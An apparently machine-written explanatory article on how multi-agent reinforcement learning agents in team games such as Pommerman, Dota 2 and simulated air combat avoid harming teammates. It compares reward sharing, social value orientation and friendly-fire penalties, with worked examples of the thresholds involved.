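# How agents in team games learn not to harm their teammates

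## Team games in which an agent can hurt its allies

In many team games, a player's moves can injure, block or kill a teammate. Programs usually learn such games through multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs, called agents, act in the same environment and each learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Where the rules allow such harm, whether an agent learns to avoid it depends on what the agent can see, what its reward is based on, and who its partners were during training.

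### How agents learn in teams

A game runs in time steps. At each step an agent receives an observation, which is the part of the game it can see, and chooses an action. The rule that turns its observations so far into its next action is its policy, usually a neural network that gives each action a probability. The actions of all the agents together move the game to its next state and produce a reward. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, set out the formal version for a team with a single goal. In state $s$ the agents take a joint action $\mathbf{u}$, every member receives the same reward $r(s,\mathbf{u})$, and the team tries to maximise the return, a discounted sum of rewards:

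$$R_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_{t+i}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$) makes later rewards count for less. This matters because the consequences of harming an ally often come late. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value in Samvelyan and colleagues' experiments, a reward ten steps ahead keeps about 90% of its weight, and a reward 800 steps ahead keeps about 0.03%.

The simplest way to train a team is to let each agent learn from its own observations alone. *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026), a paper that presents a battle simulator, notes that this makes each agent's environment unstable, because the other agents keep changing as they learn. The common alternative is centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, the algorithm may use the full state of the game and everything the agents observe, but during play each agent has only its own observations.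 *TLeague* (2020), a framework for large-scale training, applies this method to the bombing game Pommerman. Each agent acts on its own partial view of the board, while a separate value network, which estimates how well the team will do, takes in the internal states of both teammates. Training can therefore take account of a teammate that the acting agent cannot see.

Agents also need others to practise with. In self-play, an agent practises with copies or past versions of itself. This takes few resources, but an agent trained only this way may come to rely on its ally moving exactly as it would. Researchers can check for this by testing the agent with a held-out partner, which is a teammate it did not train with, or by using cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Zero-shot coordination means playing well with a held-out partner from the first episode (one complete play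 of the game), without further training.

### Pommerman

*Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018) turned the console game Bomberman into a research benchmark in which an agent can very easily kill its own teammate. Four agents start in the corners of an 11 by 11 board, with teammates in opposite corners in team mode. Rigid walls are permanent, but bombs can destroy wooden ones. Wooden walls initially block every path between the agents, so agents can reach one another only after bombs clear the way. At each step, every agent picks one of six actions: stay, move in one of four directions, or lay a bomb.

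A bomb explodes ten steps after an agent lays it. Flames spread along its row and column, to a distance set by the agent's blast strength, and linger for two steps. They kill any agent they reach, including the one that laid the bomb and that agent's teammate. They also set off any other bombs they reach. Pommerman's *Getting Started*, the official guide for competitors, adds two rules that affect allies. A blast ends at the first agent or wall in its way, so one agent can shield another. Two agents that try to enter the same cell bounce back to where they were.

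Half of the wooden walls hide a power-up, which gives an agent an extra bomb, a longer blast or the ability to kick bombs. A kicked bomb slides one cell per step until it hits a wall, an agent or another bomb, and it may well slide out of the kicker's view. Resnick and colleagues specified a window of 5 by 5 cells around each agent, but *Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) and *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* (Huynh, Cao and Wu, 2024) both describe a window of 9 by 9, or 4 cells in every direction. Even with the larger window, an agent cannot see its teammate at the start. It can see the timer and strength of each bomb in view, but Gao and colleagues point out that it often cannot work out who placed the bomb, because too much of the board is hidden.

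A team wins when both opponents are dead, and the game is a tie if each side still has a living member after 800 steps. The only reward comes at the end and goes to the whole team. In the version that *Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models* (2022) uses, it is +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. In an example from Gao and colleagues, one agent kills an opponent and then blows itself up, its teammate kills the other opponent, and both receive the full reward, so the first agent's suicide is reinforced. An agent that kills its teammate and then both opponents would also receive the full reward.

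Resnick and colleagues hoped that the benchmark would encourage research on playing with unfamiliar teammates, a subject they called underexplored. The competition they ran at NeurIPS in 2018 did not test this, because each entrant submitted two agents that played together. Gao and colleagues' entry, Skynet, was two copies of one network.

### Kinds of harm

A Pommerman bomb does area damage, which hurts everyone in the region regardless of the target. A single-target attack does direct damage when the target turns out to be an ally. Obstruction means getting in an ally's way, with one's body or an object. Abandonment means withholding help that the ally needed and the agent could have given. An agent needs different knowledge to avoid each kind of harm. To avoid direct damage, it must tell friend from foe. To avoid area damage, it must predict where the ally will be when the blast comes,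 which in Pommerman is ten steps ahead. To avoid obstruction, it must know where the ally wants to go.

The same action can be safe or harmful depending on what a teammate does. In the Apprentice Firemen Game from *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), two agents must put out a fire together, and each chooses an explosive device, a fire extinguisher or a fire blanket. They do best when both choose explosives. If only one does, debris can hit a partner holding an extinguisher, but a blanket protects its holder. An agent therefore needs some idea of its partner's choice to judge whether its explosive is safe to use.

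An agent can hurt its allies without a weapon by getting in their way. In Level-Based Foraging, agents gather food on a grid. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) describes how a hostile team member in this game can permanently deadlock the team by deliberately blocking the others or colliding with them. Two cooperative agents can presumably cause the same deadlock by accident in a narrow passage.

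In Overcooked, two cooks in a small kitchen fetch ingredients, cook soup and deliver it for a shared score. Neither can be wounded, but *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) lists the game among the benchmarks in which bodies block movement. Harm in this game means blocking the partner's path, colliding with them or spoiling their work, for example by dropping an ingredient into a pot they were about to use.

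In capture the flag, each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. Unity's *ML-Agents plays DodgeBall* presents a version in which players throw balls and a team can score only while its own flag is at home. An agent typically harms its allies by leaving that flag unguarded, because the flag carrier can't score if it is stolen. Balls can also hurt teammates, depending on the configuration. An early version of Unity's code has a parameter for the team that a ball ignores, which a comment calls the friendly-fire mechanic. The best-known capture-the-flag experiments used the shooter Quake III, and a later discussion of human teammates covers them.

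Abandonment is the hardest of these to detect from a score, and some designers try to remove the motive for it. *RTSGameBench* (2026), a test of vision-language models in a strategy game, pairs a model with an ally it does not control in a 30-second, two-against-two battle. The score covers the whole team's units, so a model gains nothing by preserving its own at the ally's expense, though it may still fail to notice that the ally is in trouble. Pommerman's shared result does not ensure that an agent helps its teammate either. Gao and colleagues observe that an agent that camps in a corner while its teammate kills both opponents earns as much as the teammate does.

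### Harm compared with what?

To say that an agent harmed its ally is to compare two courses of events, the one that happened and one that would have happened otherwise. Let $W_j$ stand for how ally $j$ fares, say 1 if it is alive at the end of the episode and 0 if it is dead. The harm that an agent does to $j$ by taking action $a$ rather than a baseline action $b$ is then

$$H_j(a, b) = \mathbb{E}[W_j \mid b] - \mathbb{E}[W_j \mid a]$$

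where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that chance and the other players might do. A positive value means harm and a negative one means help. The trouble lies in choosing $b$.

In Pommerman, an agent can get its teammate killed by blocking its escape from a bomb. For example, an agent might walk down a corridor one cell wide, with rigid walls on both sides and a wooden wall at the far end. It lays a bomb against the wood and steps back one cell, but its teammate has followed it in and is standing directly behind it. Two agents cannot share a cell, so the bomber is stuck. If the teammate stays there for the whole countdown, the explosion kills the bomber, whose body shields the teammate from the blast.

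A tally by bomb owner counts the bomber's death as a suicide and attributes no harm to the follower, which blocked the way out. The harm is also zero if the baseline is standing still, since that is what the follower did. The harm is 1 if the follower is removed from the board when the bomber turns round, or if the baseline is the best available action, which was to back out, because the bomber survives in both cases. If the baseline is an ordinary competent player, and such players back out nine times in ten, the harm is 0.9. If the follower is removed from the whole game, the harm may be negative, because the bomber would have faced two opponents alone and might have died much earlier.

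A count of friendly fire can also include deaths that are not harm when the agent's action is compared with standing still. For example, an agent's bomb might kill its ally on the same step that an enemy bomb would have killed that ally anyway.

Standing still is a convenient baseline for measuring harm, since a simulator can replay the episode with one agent idle, but most obstruction and all abandonment by inaction then don't count as harm. Both count if the baseline is the best available action, but so does every failure to attempt a rescue, however slim its chances. An ordinary competent player seems the most sensible baseline of the three, though someone has to decide whose play is ordinary, and the answer will change as agents improve.

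Whether a deliberate sacrifice harms a teammate depends on what the teammate's outcome is compared with. Hawili and colleagues include eight nearly lost positions in MARL-BattleGrounds, a battle game for teams of up to five, and each position has a known winning line. In one of them, the team's Hunter has 7 of its 100 health points left and stands next to an enemy Rogue. To win, the Hunter must trap the Rogue and then act as bait for an enemy Warrior, while the team's Priest uses every heal to keep the Hunter alive. The Hunter is worse off as bait than it would be somewhere safe, but it has no safe option in this position. Nine trained and scripted systems, plus one that moved at random, lost every game from this position, and the Hunter was the victim in 98.3% of the losses. Compared with how these systems play, using the Hunter as bait leaves it better off.

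### What the rules allow

Several widely used benchmarks fix whether friendly fire is possible before any learning starts. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in StarCraft II, the attack action takes an enemy's number as its argument, so an agent cannot choose to attack an ally. Only healing units can target allies. These limits apply only to targeting, and splash damage from units such as Colossi and Banelings follows the StarCraft II engine's damage rules.

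In TABX, attacking units cannot hurt allies with their weapons, but they might hurt them by colliding with them. Units strike into a rectangle in front of them instead of picking targets, and a strike is possible whenever another unit's body overlaps that rectangle. The simulator then filters the overlapping units by role, so an attacking unit hits only the nearest enemy. Collisions can still affect allies, and their impact depends on the units' weights. A Mammoth weighs 50 and a Healer weighs 1, and the terrain can include lava, so under these rules a Mammoth could accidentally push its own Healer into lava and kill it. Dead units stay solid and continue to block the way.

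In MARL-BattleGrounds, the action format has slots for teammates as well as enemies, but damaging abilities can target only enemies, and a mask removes illegal choices before the policy picks an action. Agents can still undo a teammate's work indirectly. The Hunter's trap stuns an enemy for four steps, but any later damage breaks it, so a teammate that shoots the trapped enemy frees it. *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023) describes a survival game with close-range weapons. In the team variants, agents can attack only those outside their team.

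MAgent2, a collection of grid battles with up to hundreds of agents, includes games in which agents can hurt their teammates and games in which they can't. In Battle, according to the Farama Foundation, which maintains the collection, attacks on teammates do not register. In *Combined Arms* they do. Under that game's default rewards, an agent loses 0.1 for any attack. Hitting an opponent adds 0.2, for a net gain of 0.1, and killing one adds 5. Hitting a teammate adds nothing, so the attacker loses 0.1, the same as for attacking an empty cell. Each hit takes 2 of an agent's 10 health points, so five hits in one turn kill a teammate, and the attackers lose a total of 0.5. The victim loses 0.1 for dying. These rewards give agents a reason to prefer enemies as targets but no particular reason to hold fire when a teammate is in the way.

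| Game | Can an attack hurt an ally? | Do allies' bodies block? | How an ally's loss enters the default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge | No, by targeting | Yes | Only through fewer kills and a lower chance of winning |
| TABX | No | Yes, even when dead | Directly, as lost team health |
| MARL-BattleGrounds | No | Yes | Through the final result |
| MAgent2 Battle | No | Partly | Not in the attacker's own reward |
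| MAgent2 Combined Arms | Yes | Partly | Not in the attacker's own reward |
| Fanti's survival game | No | Yes | Directly, where the variant pays for survival |
| Pommerman | Yes | Yes | Through the final result |

TanksWorld, a tank battle that a later section takes up, sides with Pommerman and lets shells hit friends.

A policy trained where allies are immune does not learn to avoid hitting them, so in a game with friendly fire it would spare them only by chance. Training makes an action more likely when it brings a higher return than the alternatives. If an ally steps in front of an archer in TABX, the arrow still hits the nearest enemy and the return from shooting is the same, so training never teaches the policy to hold fire when an ally is in the way. In the StarCraft games, the policy cannot even try to attack an ally, because the network has no output for it.

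Habits learned in a game where allies are immune to an agent's attacks might make the agent more dangerous to its teammates in a game where they are not. Hawili and colleagues compared nine systems and found that the stronger ones kept their agents closer together, with a rank correlation of −0.90 between spacing and rating, though they treat this trend as exploratory. Staying close helps in their game because some classes strengthen or protect allies within two units of them. Under Pommerman's rules, a single bomb could kill the whole group. Policies from immune-ally games may still have learned to keep out of each other's way and to protect each other, because both affect the return. In TABX, for example, the reward rises and falls with the team's average health, so healing an ally increases it.

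### Measuring harm

The simplest measure is the number of allies that an agent's own team kills per episode. Computing it requires a record of who caused each death, which the players themselves often don't have. Gao and colleagues suggest changing Pommerman so that training has access to the owner and the kicker of every bomb. The count should also be paired with other measures, because an agent can bring it to zero by never attacking, which makes the agent useless to its allies. Resnick and colleagues found that learning agents in Pommerman tend to settle on never using the bomb, since bombs kill them early on.

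Ally deaths per enemy killed corrects for this. Suppose one team kills 1.6 enemies and 0.2 allies per episode, and another kills 0.2 enemies and 0.05 allies. The second team kills a quarter as many allies per episode but twice as many per enemy killed (0.25 against 0.125). The ratio is unstable when kills are rare, so it is better to add up the counts from many episodes before dividing.

*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports kills, losses and friendly kills separately for each type of aircraft. When the reward included a penalty for damaging a friend, friendly fire fell and draws rose notably, which the paper presents as a sign of more cautious flying. Friendly kills need to be reported alongside the results of the games, because the penalty would look like a success judged by friendly kills alone but might look like a failure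 judged only by wins.

In games where agents can't kill their teammates, such as Overcooked, harm can be measured by counting collisions and the steps an agent spends blocked by an ally. These counts also need to be reported with the score, because two cooks who stay in opposite corners will never collide, even if they get little done.

Win rate, the main measure in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, is by itself almost useless for measuring harm to teammates. Huynh and colleagues report that their Pommerman agent won 98.85% of its games against the standard baseline agent and 1.75% against one of the best competition entries. They also track its Elo rating and the average number of enemies killed. None of these figures shows whether both teammates survived a win or one of them killed the other.

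MARL-BattleGrounds can keep a more detailed record of 11,192 quantities per game, 81% of which identify who did what to whom. The game has no friendly fire, but the log does capture neglect, and Hawili and colleagues used it to study what happens when a stranger joins the team. In their best system, which had trained only beside copies of itself, they replaced one of the five agents with an agent of the same class from another training method. Of 25 such strangers, 24 made the team's result worse, by 0.8 to 7.2 points per game. The four remaining agents hardly changed where they stood. The team's Priest could have healed 20 of the strangers, and it gave 19 of them less healing, relative to the damage they took, than it had given the agents they replaced.

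## Sharing reward among teammates

An agent that gains when its teammate does well has a reason not to hurt that teammate. The strength of that reason depends on how much of the teammate's reward the agent receives and how much hurting the teammate changes that reward.

### Private, shared and partly shared reward

Let $\rho_i$ be what agent $i$ earns for itself at a given step, in a team of $n$. Private reward is

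$$r_i = \rho_i$$

and full sharing gives every member the team's average:

$$r_i = \bar\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\rho_j$$

If an ally dies and loses 1 unit of reward, agent $i$'s reward doesn't change under private reward, but it falls by $1/n$ under full sharing, where every agent receives the team's average. Some designers give every agent the total instead, which makes all rewards $n$ times larger but doesn't change how actions rank.

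Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mixed the two to train OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at Dota 2, a battle game between teams of five heroes. They called the mixing weight team spirit, $\tau$:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

The team's total reward is the same for every $\tau$, so raising $\tau$ only shifts more of the penalty for a death from the victim to its teammates. The penalty for a death is 1. With $\tau = 0.3$, the victim bears 0.76 of it and each of its four teammates bears 0.06. With $\tau = 1$, each of the five heroes bears 0.2.

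Even a penalty of 0.2 is small compared with the reward for the game's result. Each hero receives 5 for a win and -5 for a loss, because training subtracts the average enemy reward from every hero's own. A penalty of 0.2 is therefore equivalent to a drop of two percentage points in the chance of winning. The penalty also shrinks during the game, since Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the result by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After half an hour, a teammate's death reduces the reward of each of the others by about 0.04, not counting a separate penalty for lost health.

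Berner and colleagues raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1.0 during training. In a second, shorter run called Rerun, they began raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 on about the thirteenth day, and the agents matched the original system's skill before the planned rise to 1.0. They started low to reduce noise, because when five heroes share every reward, it is hard to tell how much each hero contributed. In small comparisons, a team spirit of 0 worked best at the very start of training, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon did better. They guessed that 1.0 would be best late in training. They also tried choosing the value at random for each game and showing it to the agents, but soon stopped because it didn't help.

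Dota rarely lets a hero attack a teammate, so these results are more relevant to abandoning teammates than to friendly fire. Heroes can kill their own side's minor soldiers, which prevents the enemy from benefiting from the kill, and OpenAI Five receives a reward of 0.15 for doing so.

### The price of an ally's death

Suppose the only reward is a shared +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. With win probability $p$ and no draws, the expected reward is $2p - 1$. An ally's death therefore reduces the agent's expected reward only if it lowers $p$. If it lowers $p$ by 0.1, the expected reward falls by 0.2.

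In a hypothetical bombing game, the team wins with probability 0.8 if only an enemy dies in the next exchange, and 0.5 if an enemy and the ally both die or if nobody dies. The agent can lay a risky bomb or a careful one.

| | Only an enemy dies | Enemy and ally die | Nobody dies | Win probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky bomb | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Careful bomb | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.62 | 0.24 |

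Under the team reward, the agent chooses the risky bomb, which kills the ally 30% of the time. In this game, an enemy's death adds 0.6 to the expected reward and an ally's death subtracts 0.6, so the agent gives the two deaths equal weight. The risky bomb kills an enemy 80% of the time, which adds 0.48, while the danger to the ally subtracts only 0.18. An extra penalty of more than 0.2 for each dead ally would reverse the choice. The next section covers such penalties.

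The risky bomb is the right choice if the designers care only about winning, but not if the ally's survival matters in itself, as it might to a human teammate who has to sit out the rest of the game. In some cases, losing an ally doesn't reduce the team's chance of winning at all. In Pommerman, for example, a team that kills the last enemy with a bomb still wins if the same bomb kills an ally.

Agents can learn from the game's result alone, though slowly. Berner and colleagues removed all the intermediate rewards in one small run, and the agents reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where a hand-written program scores about 100. They seemed weak early in each game but had learned to coordinate their fights towards the end. The run needed a planning horizon of an hour of play instead of the usual three minutes, because an early mistake might not affect the reward until the game was over.

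Another option is to penalize the whole team when any member dies. *DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a team of aircraft with a shared reward that rises with each kill and falls with each death, in addition to a reward for the win or loss. Each aircraft also has private rewards for pointing at a nearby enemy, evading missiles and staying inside the combat zone. A teammate's death therefore carries a fixed penalty even when the battle is already decided. The reward has no separate term for friendly fire, so the penalty would be the same if a teammate had caused the death.

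### Three reward schemes in air combat

*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj et al.) compares private and partly shared reward in a game where an agent can shoot down its own wingman. In the simulation, two planes fight two others, all at the same altitude. Each side has one plane of each type. The first type is more agile and carries rockets as well as a cannon with a range of 2 km. The second has only a cannon, but it has a range of 4.5 km and is more likely to hit. Cannon fire may destroy anything in a cone in front of the plane. Each agent can see its wingman's position and speed, and the angle at which it lies.

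Under the base scheme, rewards are private. A kill pays between 1 and 2, and an agent loses 2 if an opponent shoots it down, 2 if it destroys a friend and 5 if it flies off the map. An agent whose own wingman shoots it down loses nothing directly. The second scheme, Friendly Punishment, also takes 2 from the victim of a friendly kill. The third, Shared Fraction, keeps the base rewards and adds half of what the wingman earns:

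$$r_i = \rho_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho_k$$

where $k$ is the wingman. From these rules one can work out what each death costs at the moment it happens.

| Scheme | Friendly kill: cost to shooter | Friendly kill: cost to victim | Enemy kill: cost to victim | Enemy kill: cost to victim's wingman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Friendly Punishment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Shared Fraction | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

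Neither change increases the shooter's penalty for killing a teammate. Sharing passes on half of the victim's penalty, but the base rewards don't penalize a victim of friendly fire. The shooter does lose its half of what the wingman would have earned later, but this is a weak deterrent. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 50 steps ahead keeps only about 8% of its weight, and episodes can last 300 steps. Combining sharing with a penalty for the victim would have reduced the shooter's reward by 3, but the experiment did not include that combination.

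The researchers trained agents under each scheme and evaluated them over 1,000 episodes against scripted opponents, which carried more ammunition. The training curves did not differ clearly between schemes. In the evaluation, the base scheme gave the best combat results and Shared Fraction the worst.

The fall in friendly kills and the rise in draws mentioned earlier came from Friendly Punishment. Friendly kills fell only slightly, and every other kind of event that the researchers counted, including enemy kills, also became slightly rarer. The planes may therefore have hit their teammates less often because they fought less, and the ratio of friendly kills to enemy kills may not have improved. Because the added penalty goes to the plane that gets hit, planes probably learn to stay out of a wingman's line of fire more than they learn to hold their own fire.

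Selmonaj and colleagues concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire produces better fighters, and they kept the base scheme. They later trained a commander, a higher-level policy that tells each plane whether to fight or escape, and left friendly kills out of its reward. Sharing clearly hurt the results of the fights, but whether it reduced friendly kills is unknown, because their breakdown of kills and losses compares the base scheme only with Friendly Punishment.

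### Lazy agents

Under the base scheme, both types of plane earned an average reward of about 1 per episode. Under Shared Fraction, the agile planes earned more and the others less, which the researchers took as a sign of lazy agents.

A lazy agent contributes little because it receives the shared reward anyway. Suppose one plane learns to shoot before the other. The second plane's reward then rises whether or not it does anything useful, so it depends little on the plane's own actions. The actions it tries while learning may also disrupt the first plane's attacks, which lowers the reward of both. Training then favours staying out of the way. The difference in reward between the two types does not prove that this happened in the air-combat experiment, since the second type has no rockets and turns more slowly. Counting the shots each type fired would help to settle the question.

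A lazy agent harms its teammates by abandoning them, as the Pommerman agent that camps in a corner does, and a count of friendly fire would not include this harm. Difference rewards, covered in a later section, give each agent credit for what its own action changed and so remove much of the reason for laziness.

Full sharing can also produce too many helpers. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, studied agents that care partly about themselves, partly about their team and partly about everyone. They call the three weights an agent's credo:

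$$r_i = \psi\rho_i + \phi\,\bar\rho_{\text{team}} + \omega\,\bar\rho_{\text{all}}, \qquad \psi + \phi + \omega = 1$$

OpenAI Five's rule is the case with $\phi = \tau$ and $\omega = 0$. The main test was Cleanup, a game in which agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Apples grow only while somebody keeps a nearby river clean, and cleaning earns no reward. Six agents played in three teams of two, with eight training runs for each setting of the weights.

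When all six agents shared all their reward, a typical run ended with four cleaners and only two pickers, and an average reward of 230.3 per episode. The cleaners received so much reward from the two pickers that they never learned to pick apples themselves. When agents put a weight of 0.2 on their own reward and 0.8 on everyone's, two cleaned and four picked, and the average rose by a third to 305.5. Agents did almost as well, averaging 299.4, with 0.8 on their team's reward and 0.2 on their own. The average fell to 249.8 when the team's weight was 0.6 and their own was 0.4, because some agents who should have been cleaning went after apples instead, and completely selfish agents did worst.

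Like the air-combat experiment, these results show that more sharing is not always better for the team, though a little selfishness helped in one game and complete selfishness won in the other. Radke and colleagues measured cooperation, reward, division of labour and equality. They did not report how often agents in Cleanup used their beam to punish each other, which would have been a natural measure of harm. In a follow-up, *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023), the system tunes the weights during learning instead of keeping them fixed.

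### Social value orientation

All the sharing rules so far give an agent's own reward at least as much weight as any one teammate's. Social value orientation, an idea from social psychology, also covers agents that put others first. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as an angle. If $\bar\rho_{-i}$ is the average reward of everyone except agent $i$, the observed angle is

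$$\theta_{\text{obs}} = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar\rho_{-i}}{\rho_i}\right)$$

and the agent maximises its own reward minus a penalty for missing its target angle $\theta$:

$$U_i = \rho_i - w\,|\theta - \theta_{\text{obs}}|$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. A target of 0° makes an agent selfish, 45° makes it prefer equal shares, and 90° makes it want the reward to go to others. The penalty depends only on the proportions, so an equal split of very little satisfies a 45° agent as well as an equal split of a lot.

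McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, replaced this with a weighted sum:

$$U_i = \rho_i\cos\theta + \bar\rho_{-i}\sin\theta$$

In a team of two, if an action would raise an agent's reward by $g$ and lower its ally's by $h$, the sum leads the agent to avoid the action when $\tan\theta > g/h$. At $\theta = 45°$, which amounts to full sharing, the agent avoids it only when the ally would lose more than the agent gains.

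In the example of the two bombs, suppose each agent earns 1 for each enemy it kills and loses 1 when it dies. Compared with the careful bomb, the risky one raises the bomber's reward by 0.4 on average and lowers its ally's by 0.3. The bomber chooses the careful bomb only above about 53°, so it has to give its ally's reward more weight than its own. At 90° it has no reason of its own to kill enemies and might stop fighting.

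The threshold is lower in Coins, the game used by McKee, Bai and Fiske. Two players walk around a room and collect coins in their two colours. Any coin gives the player who takes it 1 point, but a coin of the partner's colour also takes 2 points from the partner, so an agent with an angle above about 27° should leave those coins alone. The experiment compared agents at 0° and 45°, trained in self-play. The selfish 0° agents took every coin they could and never learned to avoid their partner's, and the pair's combined score stayed around zero. The 45° agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned to leave their partner's. Each of the partner's coins an agent takes does the same harm, so counting them measures the harm directly, and concern for the partner's reward reduced it. Avoiding these coins also requires some precision, since the 45° agents took more of them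 when the researchers replaced a share of the agents' moves with random ones.

In the earlier study, McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents to play in groups of five in two games, Cleanup and HarvestPatch. In HarvestPatch, a patch of apples dies permanently once an agent eats its last apple. Any agent could fire a beam that took 50 reward from its target and 1 from the shooter. Selfish agents fired so often at first that their returns were negative, but they quickly learned to stop. They didn't need any concern for others to learn this, because each shot lost them reward and gained them nothing. The same agents kept stripping the apple patches and neglecting the river, because that harm was a by-product of earning reward.

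Populations of only 45° agents did little better than selfish ones. In HarvestPatch their combined return was 666, compared with 588 for selfish populations, and in Cleanup both were close to zero. Populations of 90° agents earned 1,553 in HarvestPatch and 564 in Cleanup, but nearly all the agents held back for the benefit of others, and a few got most of the apples. On a scale where 1 means equal shares, these populations scored 0.29 in HarvestPatch and 0.41 in Cleanup. Populations with mixed angles averaging 75° earned less in HarvestPatch (1,168) and far more in Cleanup (1,939), and they shared the reward much more equally in both.

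In two of the mixed populations, agents with higher angles more often left the last apple in a patch, kept more distance from others and cleaned more of the river. These behaviors measure restraint and help, but the study does not compare how often agents with different angles fired the beam. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) extends the approach to other games, including Externality Mushrooms, in which one player's choices can immediately help or harm the other.

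### Unfamiliar teammates

A sharing weight acts only during training. When the agent later plays with a stranger, it gets no reward that could correct the habits it formed with its old partners, and those habits may depend on the old partners' skill. Suppose the training partner always escapes the risky bomb, which still kills an enemy 80% of the time. The bomb is then worth 0.48 to the team, twice as much as the careful one, so full sharing teaches the agent to use it freely. With a slower stranger who dies half the time, the risky bomb is worth only 0.18, less than the careful one. The agent will still keep laying it unless it has learned to tell slow partners from quick ones.

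Most of these experiments could not reveal such a failure. OpenAI Five's heroes were controlled by five copies of one network, so every teammate in training followed the same policy. In the air-combat experiment, each plane flew with a wingman from its own training run. McKee and colleagues drew their test groups of five from the population of 30 that had trained together, so teammates were more varied, but none came from outside that population.

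Radke and colleagues did find that agents can learn to help others outside their team. In a second experiment, 25 agents in five teams met in random pairs and played a prisoner's dilemma, in which helping lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 5. The agents could see which team their counterpart belonged to. Even when they were trained only on their own team's reward, and so had no incentive to help outsiders, almost all of them learned to help outsiders too. The researchers suspect that the strong positive feedback from helping teammates, along with steadier rewards, made the agents more likely to learn to help in general. The agents had met these outsiders throughout training, so this experiment did not test held-out partners either.

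Coins is the exception. McKee, Bai and Fiske had 501 people play with agents trained only in self-play. The participants found the 45° agents much warmer than the selfish ones and preferred them as partners. One called a selfish agent "hateful and mean". Some admitted taking coins from the 45° agents because it was easy, and felt guilty about it.

The ratings suggest that the agents kept leaving their partner's coins alone when the partner was unfamiliar, though ratings are only indirect evidence of harm. This kind of transfer is also unusually easy in Coins, because an agent only needs to see a coin's colour, which means the same thing with any partner. To keep a bomb from hurting a teammate, an agent would have to predict where that teammate will be ten steps later.

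## Penalties for hitting a teammate

Sharing reward gives an agent a reason to spare its teammate only as far as the teammate's death lowers the score. A designer who wants more protection than that can subtract a fixed penalty $c$ for each ally the agent harms:

$$r_i' = r_i - c\,k_i$$

where $k_i$ is the number of allies that agent $i$ harms at that step. Gao and colleagues penalized a teammate's death when they trained Skynet, which a later section covers. The designer has to decide how large $c$ should be and what counts as harm.

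### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a dangerous action brings $\Delta R$ more expected reward than a safe one, and harms $\Delta k$ more allies on average. Training favours the safe action only if

$$c > \frac{\Delta R}{\Delta k}$$

In the example of the two bombs, the careful bomb lowers the team's expected reward by 0.06 but avoids a 30% risk of killing the ally, so it is the better choice once $c$ exceeds 0.06/0.3, or 0.2.

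Now suppose the agent earns 1 for each enemy it kills and nothing for winning. It earns 0.8 on average with the risky bomb and 0.4 with the careful one, so $c$ must exceed 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33.

These two thresholds are on different scales. Under the team reward, an enemy's death adds 0.6 and an ally's death already subtracts 0.6, which a penalty of 0.2 raises to 0.8. When the agent is rewarded only for kills, the penalty has to supply the whole deduction for an ally's death. In both cases, the careful bomb is the better choice once an ally's death subtracts more than 1.33 times what an enemy's death adds. A penalty of 0.5 would be more than enough under the team reward and far too small under the kill-only reward, so designers can't copy a value of $c$ from one reward scheme to another.

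The threshold also depends on the training partner. If the partner is quick and the risky bomb kills it only 10% of the time, the threshold rises to 4 when the agent is rewarded for kills. If the partner always escapes, no penalty is large enough, because the agent never incurs it. The agent will then keep using risky bombs when paired with a slower teammate it hasn't trained with.

### TanksWorld

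*TanksWorld* (Rivera, Lyons and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulated tank battle for studying the trade-off between winning and avoiding harm. Two teams, typically of five tanks each, fight among trees, rocks and buildings while neutral tanks wander at random. Each tank receives an image of the arena with separate layers for allies, visible enemies, neutral tanks and obstacles, so it doesn't have to work out which tanks are allies. It controls its speed, turning and gun. Tanks also share enemy positions with allies within a set distance. This gives teammates a reason to stay close together, which presumably puts more of them in the line of fire.

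The simulator counts allied, neutral and enemy kills separately for each tank, and researchers choose how to weigh them. In one illustrative scheme, each enemy kill adds 1 point, and each ally or neutral tank lost subtracts 1. With two neutral tanks, scores range from −7 to 5. A penalty of 1 would be too small in the bomb example, because an agent that gets 1 point per enemy kill chooses the careful bomb only if the penalty is above 1.33.

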